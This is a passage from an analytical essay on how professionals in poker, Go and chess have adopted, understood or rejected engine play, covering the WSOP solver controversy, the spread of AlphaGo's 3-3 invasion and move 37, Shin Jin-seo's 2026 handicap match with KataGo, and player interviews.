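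This makes endorsement harder to judge in poker than in chess or Go. A player who has forgotten the solver's answer can always claim that she was exploiting her opponent. The claim is more convincing if she can say beforehand what the equilibrium play is, which mistake she expects her opponent to make, and what would make her return to equilibrium play.

### The missing hand histories

Poker has no published equivalent of the studies that scored decades of Go moves with KataGo, partly because researchers lack easy access to records of hands. *Recording and Describing Poker Hands* proposes a standard format for hands and suggests that it could lead to an open database like those in chess. Online sites hold enormous records, and researchers have sometimes obtained them. *Beyond Chance* (2015) used hundreds of millions of observations of players' hands to show that results depend partly on skill,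 but it didn't examine changes in strategy, and it appeared just as solvers were going on sale. Firms that sell solvers publish a good deal about what their software recommends, but this doesn't show how professionals play.

Results are a poor guide to whether a player has improved. *Beyond Chance* estimates that skill outweighs luck after about 1,500 hands, but this applies to a population that includes very bad players. Brown and Sandholm couldn't determine individual results with statistical significance for the professionals who played Pluribus, even though the experiment lasted 10,000 hands. A player who improved one kind of bet would have little chance of seeing the benefit in her winnings.

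Researchers could answer some of the questions without seeing anyone's hidden cards, because limps, bet sizes, continuation bets and donk bets are visible to the whole table. If a site released hands from 2010, 2016 and 2022, researchers could compare how often the same players made each bet on similar flops, and how soon each habit changed after solvers went on sale. To judge whether the bets were good, they would need the hidden cards, which the site has. They would also have to allow for changes in the players' opponents, because the best strategy against the players of 2010 differs from the best strategy against those of 2022.

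Some indirect evidence suggests that people still don't play like programs. *Rational AI* (Haaf et al., 2021) compared how people and an AI reacted to events that tend to provoke irrational decisions in poker, and concluded that such patterns might identify which players were human. Card Player's *Man vs. Machine* (2026) reports that online sites look for programs playing under human names partly by their unnaturally consistent bet sizes and decisions that are "a little too perfect". This method would work badly if professionals had learned to reproduce a solver's strategy exactly.

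### The laptop at the final table

In July 2024 Tamayo, who had spoken three years earlier about how hard it is to carry out complex strategies, won the World Series of Poker main event and $10 million. During the final table he often consulted friends among the spectators between hands. One of them, Dominik Nitsche, a professional who founded a poker-training company, had a laptop with him. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *WSOP makes rule changes following last year’s Main Event controversy* says that photographs appeared to show Nitsche running poker software. Scott Burnham, a law professor who writes for Card Player, thought it was unclear what was on the screen.

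Critics accused the group of running solver simulations during play. In a 2025 Card Player profile, *Jonathan Tamayo*, Nitsche replies that a coach can't enter an opponent into a machine and get an answer, so any advice has to be quite general. He had an interest in saying so, but a solver does need ranges as input, and no one at the table could have known the opponents' ranges exactly.

The written rule at the time banned poker tools only "while involved in a hand". Burnham read this as allowing them between hands, but noted that organisers had claimed wider powers in a 2023 announcement and had apparently asked players in 2024 not to use solvers anywhere in the tournament area. A Nevada law against devices that analyse betting strategy might also have applied. Jack Effel, who runs the series, said Tamayo and his friends broke no rules.

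For 2025 the organisers banned charts, apps, artificial intelligence and any other electronic assistance in the tournament room that could give a player an advantage. They also banned spectators from coaching players during an event, and players at the last three tables now have to give up their devices. Effel compared a tournament to an exam where candidates can't bring notes.

The comparison suggests that organisers thought players' notes contained more than they had memorised, and at these stakes some help would be valuable even to a very good professional. But the missing knowledge may be mostly numbers, since a player can understand why a bluff is profitable without remembering whether the solver makes it 20% or 35% of the time. Friends also commonly watched the delayed broadcast and told players what cards their opponents had held, which players could not have learned from study. The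 dispute therefore shows that professionals wanted help during play, but it is weak evidence of how well they understood the strategies they had already learned.

Players have long carried reminders. Burnham recalls that Steve Dannenmann took out index cards at the 2005 final table while deciding whether to call a bet. One had a note that folding the best hand is a mistake, but not a big one. Burnham wondered whether the 2024 rule would have covered the cards. The current rule on charts and apps isn't much clearer about handwritten advice. In Card Player's *What's The Rule On Electronic Devices At The Poker Table?* (2026), he also notes that players may still use the organisers' sports-betting app during a hand.

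Online players can study with a solver on the computer they play on. *Man vs. Machine* reports that platforms now log what users ask a solver and compare the times with records of their hands to tell whether they were studying afterwards or getting help during play. In October 2026 the site GGPoker banned all third-party software after a scandal over a "superuser", someone who can see other players' hidden cards. According to PokerNews' *Online Poker Players on GGPoker Can No Longer Use a HUD* (2026), the ban includes heads-up displays, which show statistics about each opponent during play. Players on the site who want to depart from the equilibrium will have to notice their opponents' habits themselves.

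## How particular machine moves entered professional Go

According to Shin and colleagues, Go professionals before engines learned new ideas by reviewing leading players' tournament games and discussing the moves with each other. The speed at which one human opening spread this way is a baseline for comparing how AlphaGo's moves spread later.

### An opening that spread without engines

Beheim, Thigpen and McElreath (2014), in *Strategic social learning and the population dynamics of human behavior*, traced Black's first move through 31,137 professional games up to 2009. Black nearly always starts in a corner, usually on the 4-4 point (four lines from both edges) or the 3-4 point (three lines from one edge and four from the other). The 4-4 began to spread in 1968, when the young Japanese professional Takemiya Masaki took it up. He opened with it in all but six of his 520 recorded games as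 Black. Over the next five years he won 64% of his games, slightly more than the 61.5% average for Black, and by 1977 professionals were playing the 4-4 in 78% of games.

White players adapted more slowly. In the late 1960s nearly 80% of them answered the 4-4 with a 3-4 stone in one particular neighbouring corner. By 1977 only about 30% did, because they had found replies that won more often. Kudo Norio beat Takemiya in 1978 with a 4-4 stone of his own, which later became the usual reply. Partly because opponents had learned better replies, the opening's win rate fell below that of the 3-4, and professionals used it less. Its use later rose again, reaching 82% of games in 1996.

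To separate habit from copying, the researchers fitted a model that simplifies to

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = 0.13 + 2.24\,(x-0.5) + 2.35\,(y-0.5)$$

Here $p$ is the chance that a player opens at 4-4, $x$ is the share of her own games in the past two years that began there, and $y$ is the same share for all professionals. When $x$ and $y are both 50%, $p$ is 53.2%. Raising only $x$ to 60% lifts $p$ to 58.7%, and raising only $y$ to 60% lifts it to 59.0%. The average professional therefore gave about as much weight to what others were playing as to her own habits. If the 4-4's win rate is also 10 percentage points higher than the 3-4's, the 59.0% rises to 61.4%.

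Beheim and colleagues warn that players may have been copying successful people rather than successful moves, in which case useless habits could also spread. They also found that players differed widely in how closely they followed trends. Lee Sedol was among those who followed them most closely, while Takemiya hardly followed them at all. Professionals aged 14 to 18 relied most on what others played, and reliance on personal experience peaked at 27. Choi and colleagues later found that professionals under 27 improved more than older ones once engines were available. Some of that difference may come from young players' readiness to copy others, which they had long before there were engines to learn from.

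### Move 37

Go players count lines from the edge of the board. They traditionally use the third line to take territory along the side and the fourth to build influence towards the centre. In a shoulder hit, a player places a stone diagonally above an opponent's stone to press it down towards the edge. This was a normal move against a stone on the third line, since the opponent gained only a low strip of territory. On 10 March 2016, in the second game of its match with Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a shoulder hit on the fifth line, against a stone on the fourth. Lee could then take territory one line higher than usual, which professionals thought too much to give away. *Language Has Two Parameters* (2026) puts the chance that a human professional would have played the move at about one in ten thousand, which is a measure of how unusual the move was rather than how good.

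*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) includes two accounts from people at DeepMind of the first reaction to the move. David Silver, who was in Seoul, said in a 2020 interview that Go players were so shocked that they wondered whether the operator had made a mistake. Marc Lanctot was watching in London, where his colleague Lucas Baker was explaining the game to the office. Baker was taken aback and paused, then tried to work out why AlphaGo had chosen the move. According to Lanctot, they spent the next hour or two "discussing and rationalizing what AlphaGo's plan was or could be". Both men were recalling the success of a program they had helped to build, but their accounts fit Hassabis's recollection that commentators first took the move for an error.

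AlphaGo showed only its moves, so every explanation of move 37 came from people, most of whom already knew the result. In the 2020 interview, Silver called the move brilliant and said it made a beautiful pattern in the middle of the board that won the game. The move may have won the game, but AlphaGo won four of the five games in the match and would probably have won this one with an ordinary move too. A stronger engine could now estimate how good the move was, but it could not explain why.

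An explanation that people find afterwards can still be correct. They could test it by using it to predict where another fifth-line shoulder hit would be good, then checking those positions. Looking at more than one move would give players a better basis for such an explanation. *An Analysis of AlphaGo's Unusual Moves* (온 and 정, December 2016) examined about thirty of AlphaGo's strange-looking plays and found that it used shoulder hits very often, so move 37 was an extreme case of something the program did regularly.

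Professionals were trying early fifth-line moves within months of the match, according to *Language Has Two Parameters*, and commentators still recognise such moves as references to it. Silver says that players now consider AlphaGo's fifth-line shoulder hit reasonable and that it has become part of Go knowledge. Neither source gives a measure of how common the move is. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* reports that professionals since 2016 have played slightly further from the edge on average than those of 2000–2015, but that average covers every kind of move. Fifth-line shoulder hits before and after 2016 could be counted in the game archives, though some of the later ones might be little more than tributes to AlphaGo.

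### The early invasion at the 3-3 point

An opponent can invade the corner behind a stone on the 4-4 point by playing at the 3-3 point, on the third line from both edges, and can usually live there. In return, the defender gets a wall of stones facing the centre. Teachers considered the wall worth far more than the corner when the rest of the board was empty. According to an American Go Association note about a book by Yuan Zhou, a strong player would have laughed at a weaker one for invading so early, and a teacher would have screamed.

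As an exception to the traditional advice, a player could invade when the defender already had stones along both sides, because an approach from outside would then achieve little. From early 2013 professionals were also invading against the low Chinese opening, in which the 4-4 stone belongs to a framework along one side. In *Low Chinese*, forum user moyoaji (2014) recalled being surprised by the move in a game between Ahn Kukhyun and Shin Minjun. Lin (2017), in *A new perspective on the star point and the implications thereof*, credits AlphaGo as the first player other than beginners to invade behind a 4-4 stone that had no support.

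AlphaGo played an early 3-3 invasion in two of its sixty online games under the name Master around New Year 2017, at move 19 against Kim Jiseok and at move 29 against Gu Zihao. The professional Michael Redmond says in the American Go Association's *AlphaGo-AlphaGo Game 3* (2017) that these were the only early 3-3 invasions in the series. He counted about forty in the fifty games that AlphaGo played against itself, published that May. Because AlphaGo played both sides in those games, its rate per side rose roughly twelvefold, from 2 in 60 to about 40 in 100. The comparison is rough because human opponents may have offered fewer chances to invade.

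Leela Zero, which learned without human games, also adopted the corner invasion late. 361points' *Patterns And Their Evolution Over Time In Leela-Zero Training Games* shows that the invasion was very rare through the first third of the program's versions, then suddenly became popular. The move may therefore be good only for players strong enough to handle what follows. If so, a teacher who corrected a beginner for playing it gave that pupil sound advice, even if the general theory behind the advice was wrong.

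### What AlphaGo left out

In the textbook line, the invader finished by making two small exchanges along the edge that secured the corner. Each exchange also gave the defender another stone in the wall. According to Lin, everyone who had learned the sequence made these exchanges automatically. AlphaGo omitted them. Baker and Fan (2017), in *Innovations of AlphaGo*, explain that this leaves the corner slightly less secure but the defender's wall weaker, and that the invader can still escape along the side or play the missing moves later. Baker had paused over move 37 in London, and Fan Hui is a professional player who worked with DeepMind. This time they could name the four stones that made the difference, and anyone could check the claim by playing out both versions.

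At first, professionals used the shortened line cautiously. They gave the opponent a wall but kept the next move, which they used to place a stone that limited the wall's value. Yu Zhiying and Park Yeonghun played a game of this kind on 27 March 2017. The Chinese professional Li Zhe then went further, arguing that the invasion takes away the 4-4 stone's base, the space near the edge where a group can make itself safe. He considered an ordinary approach from outside too lenient because it leaves that space available. Without a base, a wall that looks strong may need defending.

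Li Zhe tried this against Li Xuanhao on 27 April, invading at move 7. He then placed a stone on the side where it threatened to attack the wall. Lin writes that by move 25 it was hard to tell which side was attacking, and that the position favoured Li Zhe. Ke Jie, the world champion, adopted the move faster than anyone else. Lin reports that he played it in almost every official game that followed and built a winning streak. On 16 May he invaded against Li Qincheng at move 6, the earliest yet in an official game. The American Go Association note mentions later games in which he invaded on Black's third move.

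Takemiya's 4-4 took nine years to reach its first peak. The 3-3 invasion went from two examples to regular use by the world champion in under five months, although one player's use did not mean that professionals in general had adopted it. Professionals also had much less evidence from results for the invasion than Takemiya's colleagues had for the 4-4. AlphaGo had beaten everyone it played, so the move was worth trying, but two games could not show that the invasion had helped it win. The first professionals to adopt the move were therefore largely deferring to AlphaGo or experimenting.

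Li Zhe's invasion is better evidence of understanding. AlphaGo's published invasions had come at moves 19 and 29, and he worked out a reason to invade much earlier, at move 7. DeepMind then released the self-play games, in which, Redmond says, AlphaGo would invade whenever there was no urgent fighting elsewhere. Li Zhe had extended AlphaGo's idea in the same way as AlphaGo, before he could have seen those games. He may have been lucky, or have seen another strong program do the same, and many professionals were experimenting at the time. But a player who had only memorised the two Master games would have had no reason to invade so early.

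Ke Jie's view of the early invasion is harder to infer from his games. In the forum thread *The Reign of Ke Jie*, a user asked whether he thought the move was best or was just experimenting before his match with AlphaGo, and noted that he was strong enough to win despite it. His winning streak ended against Tan Xiao in a game where he did not invade, but one game isn't enough to show what he thought of the move. Lin also found that Ke Jie and Li Qincheng both mistimed a standard exchange in their game, and attributed this to inexperience with the position.

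### How far the new theory held up

By May 2017 some players were claiming that the usual approach to a 4-4 stone was a mistake and that the invasion should be the first choice. Some also wondered whether the 4-4 itself was bad. Professional practice moved only part of the way. *The Twenty Most Popular Current (2019) Joseki* (2019), a forum post based on professional games from January to 21 November of that year, gives these frequencies:

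| Sequence | About once every |
|---|---|
| Most common 3-3 invasion | 3 games |
| Second 3-3 invasion | 4 games |
| Third 3-3 invasion | 10 games |
| Fourth 3-3 invasion | 11 games |
| Two approaches to a 4-4 stone | 17 games |
| Flying Knife (begins with a 3-3 invasion) | 19 games |

The five invasion lines add up to about 0.83 per game if they never overlap. The true figure may be lower, because one sequence can turn into another. The list doesn't separate early invasions from late ones, and because it covers only one year, it can't show whether the invasion was still spreading. It does show that professionals continued to approach 4-4 stones from outside. They also kept playing the 4-4, since Beheim found that the main families of opening moves remained in use after AlphaGo. *The 3-3 Invasion 1* (2021), a blog series for amateurs by resigning in sente, still called the invasion probably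 the most prominent change in Go strategy since AlphaGo.

Engines helped players find the limits of the 3-3 invasion. In 2017 some professionals tried ignoring it and playing elsewhere, and Lin could see no argument against doing so. Users of the forum thread *Tenuki after 3-3 invasion* later estimated that this lowered a player's win rate by 10 to 15 percentage points. Before engines, professionals lost an average of about 2.5 points on an opening move, so ignoring the invasion would be a serious mistake. The invasion can also depend on ladders, which are capturing sequences that run diagonally across the board and can be affected by a stone in the far corner. In the 2019 discussion, players pointed out that one popular version works mainly when the ladder favours White, so a player who learns only the corner sequence will sometimes play it when it fails.

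Engines also brought back some old moves. Shusaku's diagonal move, named after a nineteenth-century master, appeared about once every 17 games in 2019. One participant in a discussion explained that players had come to prefer a different move before engines favoured the diagonal one. The openings in which Shusaku used it have not returned.

AlphaGo's handling of another corner sequence suggested that players had overrated walls more generally. In the complicated Magic Sword joseki, it gave its opponent a powerful wall in exchange for territory, then approached the wall as if it were a weakness. Most players would not have considered this line. Kim Jiseok, who had faced AlphaGo's first early invasion, tried it in a tournament and won. However, walls are not always overrated. Baker and Fan also show a game in which AlphaGo had little secure territory and relied on influence across the whole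 board, and another in which it played six stones in a row along the second line for only four points, to keep White's groups apart. They conclude that the value of influence depends entirely on context, which is true but gives a player little help in choosing a move in a particular position.

### Memory in a fifty-move joseki

The Flying Knife, which the professional Mi Yuting and AlphaGo both helped develop, grows out of the 3-3 invasion and can run to more than fifty moves. Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) uses its Chinese name, which translates as "Mi's flying dagger". IBTimes Australia says players also call it the AlphaGo joseki.

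Korea JoongAng Daily notes that a single deviation from such a sequence can badly damage a player's position. In a line of 53 moves, a player has to find about 26 herself. If she recalled each one correctly 98% of the time, independently of the others, she would complete the line only 59% of the time ($0.98^{26} \approx 0.59$). To complete it 90% of the time, she would need to recall each move correctly 99.6% of the time. Professionals who manage this are extremely well drilled or able to work out a forgotten move from its purpose, and probably both.

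As with Ana's corner exchange, the most revealing moment comes when the opponent leaves the known line. The Flying Knife appears in one game in nineteen, so a professional who played sixty games a year would meet it about three times. That is often enough to be worth preparing for, but too rarely for her to learn its many branches from her own games, so she has to get most of her experience from an engine.

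### Shin Jin-seo's match with two stones

The Korea Baduk Association organised Shin Jin-seo's July 2026 match with KataGo to mark ten years since Lee Sedol's match. Broadcast engines estimated that Shin's two-stone head start was worth about 18.5 points and gave him a 99% chance of winning. He had five hours, then 30 seconds a move. KataGo had 20 seconds a move, and Yangcheng Evening News reports that it had to stop calculating while Shin was thinking.

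| Game | Date | Result | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 July | KataGo won by resignation | 245 |
| 2 | 19 July | Shin won by 4.5 points | 290 |
| 3 | 21 July | Shin won by 11.5 points | 221 |

Yangcheng Evening News gives 299 moves for the second game, but the other reports agree on 290.

In the first game Shin struggled against an unfamiliar approach move in the opening, then miscalculated in the lower right and lost his lead. In the second he chose a different reply to KataGo's first move. When KataGo invaded at the 3-3 point, he played the 53-move joseki he had memorised, a form of the Flying Knife. KataGo could play the line as well as he could, so it was unlikely to gain him points, but it settled a quarter of the board. In balanced positions professionals make more errors as the late middle game goes on, according to *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, while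 error rates for strong engines seem to stay low. Shin therefore had good reason to settle part of the board early.

Shin had said beforehand that he would avoid fighting as far as possible. This is the usual advice against an engine, partly because people defer to it. Yangcheng Evening News explains that opponents tend to assume an engine has an answer ready when it starts a fight or leaves a weak group undefended. At move 102 of the second game, Shin cut KataGo's large central group in two anyway. His estimated win rate fell to 89% at one stage, but he kept the lead. He told reporters that he had held back many times before that, and made the cut only after seeing on the clock that he had time to work it out. Nobody had prepared this position, so he had to read out the cut himself, whereas he could have played the joseki entirely from memory.

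Some headlines left out the handicap. IBTimes Australia announced that Shin "Beats AI KataGo 2-1", although the article itself explained the two stones. Shin said before the match that beating KataGo on even terms was currently impossible, and the margins support this. He started with a lead of about 18.5 points and won by 4.5 and 11.5, so KataGo gained about 14 points on him in one of these wins and 7 in the other. This may exaggerate the difference, since a player who is comfortably ahead can give up points for safety.

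The commentator Park Jung-sang, a top-ranked professional, attributed the result to ten years of study with AI. He told The Korea Times that if people had not kept learning, even a three-stone handicap would have been difficult. The second game partly supports him, because no professional in 2015 could have known that version of the Flying Knife. Move quality has also risen since 2016, so today's professionals would probably need a smaller handicap than their predecessors.

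The match can't show how much smaller, since no professional of 2015 played KataGo under these conditions. Three games also can't establish how strong Shin is with two stones. If his true chance in each game were only 30%, he would still win at least two out of three about 22% of the time. He said he could not be confident of beating KataGo consistently with this handicap. He also spent months studying KataGo specifically, which is different from ten years of general improvement, though no report suggests that he used the known flaw that has let other people beat it. Professionals were also already changing before AlphaGo appeared, since the tension they sustained in their games had been rising since about 2008.

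Researchers could test Park's claim by training one program to imitate the professionals of 2015 and another to imitate those of 2026, then having each play KataGo with handicaps of two and three stones over several hundred games. Both programs would probably be weaker than the players they imitated, but the difference between their results would roughly indicate how much professionals had improved.

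## What players say in surveys and interviews

Game records can show that a professional has taken up the early 3-3 invasion, but not whether she thinks it makes for good Go. The most direct evidence of that is what players say, and they have said a great deal about engines since 2016. But their statements are unreliable in several ways.

Journalists mostly interview champions, who have succeeded with current study methods, and Lee Sedol, who is famous for losing to AlphaGo. Lower-ranked professionals who dislike engines but need the prize money are less likely to be interviewed.

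People also remember their old opinions badly, and someone who expected AlphaGo to lose to Lee in 2016 may now recall having had doubts. The European Go Federation's *In the "aftermath" of AlphaGo* collected professionals' opinions before the match. In it, Chou Chun-hsun, a former world champion, said AlphaGo would "not stand a chance" against Lee but would reach the level of top players by 2017. The Polish professional Mateusz Surma admitted soon after the match, in the federation's *AlphaGo and the future of go*, that he had expected Lee to win 5–0.

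Money can influence what players say, too. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo earned 250 million won and a luxury car from his three games with KataGo. Lee described his defeat on Google's blog in *8 years later*, and Google DeepMind (2026) published his statement that AlphaGo was a "roadmap from the future". In poker, Dominik Nitsche, who defended the use of a laptop at the 2024 final table, had founded a training company. Such ties make players' praise less informative and their criticism more informative. Lee had little reason to criticize learning from AI to Google unless he meant it, but when its Korean office interviewed him in March 2024, he compared learning Go from AI to looking at the answer sheet, according to Asia Economy's *It Felt Like Playing Tennis Against a Wall*.

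### A survey of university chess players

In *Mixture of Masters*, Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026) asked chess players whether heavy reliance on AI had flattened the differences in style between players, and 60% of the 50 respondents agreed. Most respondents were connected with a 2025 tournament for teams from 18 universities in ten countries. The competitors were students and academics, not professionals, although some were national champions. Arbiters, AI specialists and chess club members could also respond.

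If all 50 respondents answered this question, 30 agreed. Even in a random sample of that size, the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points, so the true figure could be from 46% to 74%. The respondents were volunteers, which adds an error nobody can calculate. Some questions had fewer than 50 answers. For example, 61% agreed that a modern elite grandmaster still has a dominant style, which would be impossible with 50 answers because each would count for 2%.

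The wording also encouraged agreement. Before answering, respondents read that reliance on engines had raised concern among players and scholars, and that "players increasingly converge on the same engine-approved continuations". A neutral version would also have mentioned the opposite view. The researchers had built a chess program to counteract such uniformity, and they present the survey result as support for their concern.

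When asked to assign a style to each of ten leading grandmasters, respondents largely agreed about only four. Styles may have become harder to tell apart, or some respondents may not have known the players' games well, since on average 19% said they couldn't assign a style. Only 36% thought that choices between equally good moves help make a player recognisable. Yet Carlsen's AlphaZero-like decisions in 2019, such as leaving his king more open squares, seem to have been choices of this kind. If most players don't look for style in such choices, they may underestimate how much of it remains.

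Respondents all agreed that surprise and variability remain crucial when people play each other. But Frisoni and colleagues did not ask whether the moves engines recommend are good. A player could believe that engines have made chess more uniform and still endorse all those moves, so the 60% figure measures regret about a side effect rather than rejection of engine play.

### Jang Kang-myung's interviews

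Jang Kang-myung, a Korean journalist and novelist, interviewed 30 current and former professionals and six Go experts for his book *먼저 온 미래* ("The future that came first"), published in June 2025. This is a wider range of Go players than newspapers usually speak to. He conducted the interviews between December 2023 and January 2024, according to 오마이뉴스's *AI 시대 르포 &lt;먼저 온 미래&gt;와 편집기자 기사가 관통하는 것*. Because he included former professionals, he did not hear only from players who had adapted successfully, though his interviewees were looking back almost eight years.

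The publisher's account of the book, reproduced in Librairie Coréenne's *The future came first*, describes professionals who had to discard lifelong theories and relearn Go from machines. AlphaGo turned out to be stronger in the opening, which many in the Go world had considered the creative part, than later on. They had expected the opposite, because calculation matters most late in the game. Many professionals now call AlphaGo's play creative. They are praising the moves themselves, which is closer to endorsement than saying that engines win.

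Professionals lost authority even where they kept their jobs. Fans used to want a commentator's opinion of a position, but now they expect a simple explanation of the engine's recommendations. Professionals who improve quickly may be suspected of cheating with AI. When Jang asked players what "human Go" still offers, they mentioned mistakes, visible emotions and the stories around a game, rather than the skill on which professionals' authority had been based.

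However, some professionals welcomed engines, including players who had started late, lacked early intuition or had been cut off from what the top players knew. Fanatical Futurist's *AI and intelligence* (2026) adds that more women are climbing the rankings now that training is easier to get. Jang warns that people who gain from AI will tend to see the changes it brings as desirable. Conversely, a player whose private knowledge became available to everyone has a reason to resent engines, whatever he thinks of their moves.

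Jang may have given most space to what players lost, because he argues for public control of AI and wanted to know what would happen to novelists if programs wrote excellent novels. Two reviewers of the book for 오마이뉴스 also describe the players' responses differently. One describes professionals who despaired, professionals who quit and professionals who took AI as a new teacher. The other divides them into those who refused AI, those who embraced it and those who gave up Go. Neither gives numbers, and players who refused to study with an engine did not necessarily think it played badly.

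### Players who endorse engine play and give reasons

Kim Jiseok, who has won over a thousand professional Go games, thinks it is unfair to complain that players now merely copy AI. In 동아일보's *‘알파고 쇼크 이후 10년’…바둑계서 찾은 “AI는 못하고 인간만 할 수 있는 것은?* (2026), he points out that professionals always imitated the openings of leading players and now imitate AI's instead. He adds that AI suggests a much greater variety of methods than people did, so openings have become more colourful.

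The spread of Takemiya's 4-4 opening in the 1970s supports his first point well. His second is more doubtful, because professionals have concentrated on fewer standard patterns since engines arrived, and the same article reports that novelty declined again once KataGo came into general use. Still, Kim considered what the methods added to the game before judging them, and he has tried them himself, for instance in the Magic Sword joseki.

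Nate Morse, an American Go teacher, told the blogger Frank Lantz in an interview published in *Go Lives* that people had expected to copy the engine's new patterns. He thinks they instead learned that either player may break off any standard sequence when something elsewhere on the board matters more. A player can then start several sequences, leave each unfinished and choose the order that makes the opponent's usual replies unsuitable. A pupil could apply this principle to a new position, and it also accounts for AlphaGo's shortened 3-3 invasion. However, Morse is not a professional, and one sympathetic teacher's account can't show how many professionals think this way.

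Shin Jin-seo qualified his endorsement in 동아일보's *‘신공지능’ 신진서 9단 “두고싶은 수와 AI 수 비교하며 몇년 씨름* (2026), saying that an engine's top choice is not automatically the right one. He said that a middle-game move with a 50% win rate is not much more likely to win than one with 49%, and that a person has to decide which suits the game as a whole. He sees a player's personal style in these decisions.

For a single move he is surely right, but such losses add up over a game, so players have only limited room for style.

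Carlsen has been warmer about AlphaZero. He credited it with changing his style and, according to The Decoder's *Former Go champion Lee Sedol still seems to be struggling*, called it his hero. The word "hero" doesn't show why he admired the program, and his games with the advanced rook's pawn are better evidence that he had grasped some of its ideas.

### Trusting moves they don't understand

Kim, another leading Go player, said of the engine, "It seems like it's thinking in a higher dimension" (MIT Technology Review, quoted by the forum user towforce, 2026, in *Article*). The article also reports that neither she nor Shin understands all of AI's moves. If she plays moves she doesn't understand, she is deferring to the engine and would have trouble knowing when to stop playing them.

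Korea's national Go team has organised its training around the engine. When a reporter visited the Korea Baduk Association in February 2026, the shelves of old masters' game records and joseki books were gone, and KataGo was running on about sixteen high-end graphics processors. Jin Si-young, a team coach, told the Dong-A Ilbo that the team now mostly studies games between AI programs because they are of much higher quality than human games.

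The head coach, Hong Min-pyo, thinks that professionals who understand AI better become stronger players. If he is right, following the engine without understanding it is not enough at the top, because every professional can look up the same moves. He also worries about relying on one program. China keeps its leading engine private, so if KataGo were no longer updated, he said, other countries would struggle to train professionals. Losing KataGo would hurt a team less if it had fully absorbed the engine's ideas, but the team would still lose a strong source of new ideas.

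Deference to AI can also affect how a player handles pressure. Shin was winning his first game against KataGo when he became less steady, and he went on to lose. He told Seoul Shinmun afterwards that he had been shaken by the belief that anyone who falls behind against AI can never recover.

### Adopting engine play in order to keep winning

Shin told 동아일보 that some professionals took to AI immediately after AlphaGo's match with Lee, but he wondered whether he needed to follow moves he didn't understand. He gave in in 2018, after losing several games to opponents who had studied AI games, and spent about 90% of his study time on AI for the next two or three years. He compared the move he wanted to play with the engine's choice and tried to work out why the engine rated its own higher.

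Competitive pressure led him to adopt the engine's moves, and he came to understand them afterwards, through years of work. He can now give reasons for playing or declining the engine's move, so he may no longer play these moves only to keep up. But a researcher interviewing him in early 2018 might have classed him as rejecting engine play, and one interviewing him a year later might have classed him as a reluctant adopter. Any classification of players by their statements therefore depends on when they made them.

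Six months after that interview, he told Seoul Shinmun that he owed his success to accepting AI from a young age. The two accounts are compatible, since he was only about 18 in 2018, but he left his resistance out of the later one. The earlier account is more believable because it is less flattering.

Shin says the pressure continues because everyone is getting closer to playing like AI, so a player who stops improving falls behind. He also finds risky play harder than it was before AI, because opponents who get ahead are much less likely to lose the lead. A professional may therefore choose a safe engine move over a bold one she would have preferred. Jang makes a similar argument about values, that other people's use of AI can change what a person strives for even if she never uses it herself.

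In poker, Liv Boeree described the same pressure when she warned professionals who don't study solvers. She had stopped playing professionally, so she no longer needed to justify her own way of studying, though she may still feel loyal to the methods she used. Igor Kurganov, also a former professional, endorses solvers with more reservations because he departs from their strategies more freely against weaker opponents.

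### What Lee Sedol rejects

Lee Sedol is the best-known player to have turned against the new way of learning Go. He retired in 2019, and a few months later he said on Korean television that AlphaGo had influenced his decision (Kim, *Lee Sedol*). In 2024 he told the New York Times, "I could no longer enjoy the game" (quoted in bq, 2024, *Defeated by A.I., a Legend in the Board Game Go Warns*). He added that losing to AI had meant, in a sense, that his "entire world was collapsing". 연 (2026), in *알파고로 흔들린 바둑인생... 결국 답은 나만의 생각과 실력*, attributes much of his decision to AI having changed what it meant to be a professional.

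His main complaint is that players copy moves instead of searching for them. In the MIT Technology Review article, he said that he had learned Go as an art, but that copying moves from an answer key is "no longer art". Blue Roof Politics' *Lee Se-dol, Go Champion, Looks Back on Defeating AI* summarises an interview in which he asked what a professional is for if the game has a predetermined answer. In the same interview, he acknowledged that AlphaGo had played innovative moves that convention would have kept people from considering.

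Lee Sedol's 2026 remarks about AI can sound very favourable. In September he compared the difference in strength between himself and Shin Jin-seo to that between heaven and earth, and said Go has shown how quickly people's abilities rise as they understand and study AI (Financial News, 2026). In May he had appeared with Lee Changho, another former champion, at the Korean university where Lee Sedol is now a professor. They said that people must still choose the questions and make AI's answers their own (Asia Economy, *A Decade After AlphaGo... Lee Sedol and Lee Changho*). Lee Sedol can consistently believe both that AI makes players stronger and that it took away his reason to play, and his audience probably influences which he emphasises.

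Shin disagrees with Lee about what professionals do. He told Seoul Shinmun that anyone who thinks the best imitator of AI wins has not thought deeply about Go. Both men describe their own experience, but at different stages. Lee left in his mid-thirties, about two years after professionals could first study with engines at home. By Shin's account, he was then in his late teens and partway through the years he spent working out why the engine preferred its moves. If Lee had stayed, he might have come to see the engine's moves as more than an answer key, or he might have understood them and still found that no substitute for discovering moves himself.

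The two also differ about enjoyment. Shin says Go once took up 101% of his life and caused him great stress, but now it takes up about 99% and he wants to enjoy it. He thinks spectators benefit too, because the on-screen win rate shows who is ahead, like the score in football. Kim Jiseok believes Go has kept its followers because they want to watch two people doing their best rather than see the right answer. Korean estimates give him some support, since the number of people who could play fell only 4%, from 9.2 million in 2015 to 8.83 million in 2023. But Lee stopped enjoying Go because he could no longer search for the best move at the frontier of the game, and these figures don't measure that.

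### Shuffled pieces in chess

Chess players who tire of prepared engine lines can play Freestyle chess, also called Chess960 or Fischer Random, in which the pieces behind the pawns start in the same random order for both players. The bishops must stand on squares of opposite colours, and the king must be between the rooks. There are 4 × 4 ways to place the bishops, then six squares for the queen and ten pairs of squares for the knights. The rooks and king fill the last three squares in the only permitted order, which makes 16 × 6 × 10 = 960 starting positions. A player who prepared ten positions in depth would meet one of them about once in 96 games.

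Freestyle chess shuffles the pieces on the back rank, which makes memorised openings nearly useless but doesn't affect the rest of what players learned from engines. The pawns start on their usual squares, so a player can still push a rook's pawn to h6 and leave it there, keep the tension in the centre or give up a pawn for the initiative. Players who disliked those methods would gain little from the new format, because their opponents could still use them. The format's appeal therefore suggests that players want to avoid memorising openings rather than the methods they learned from engines.

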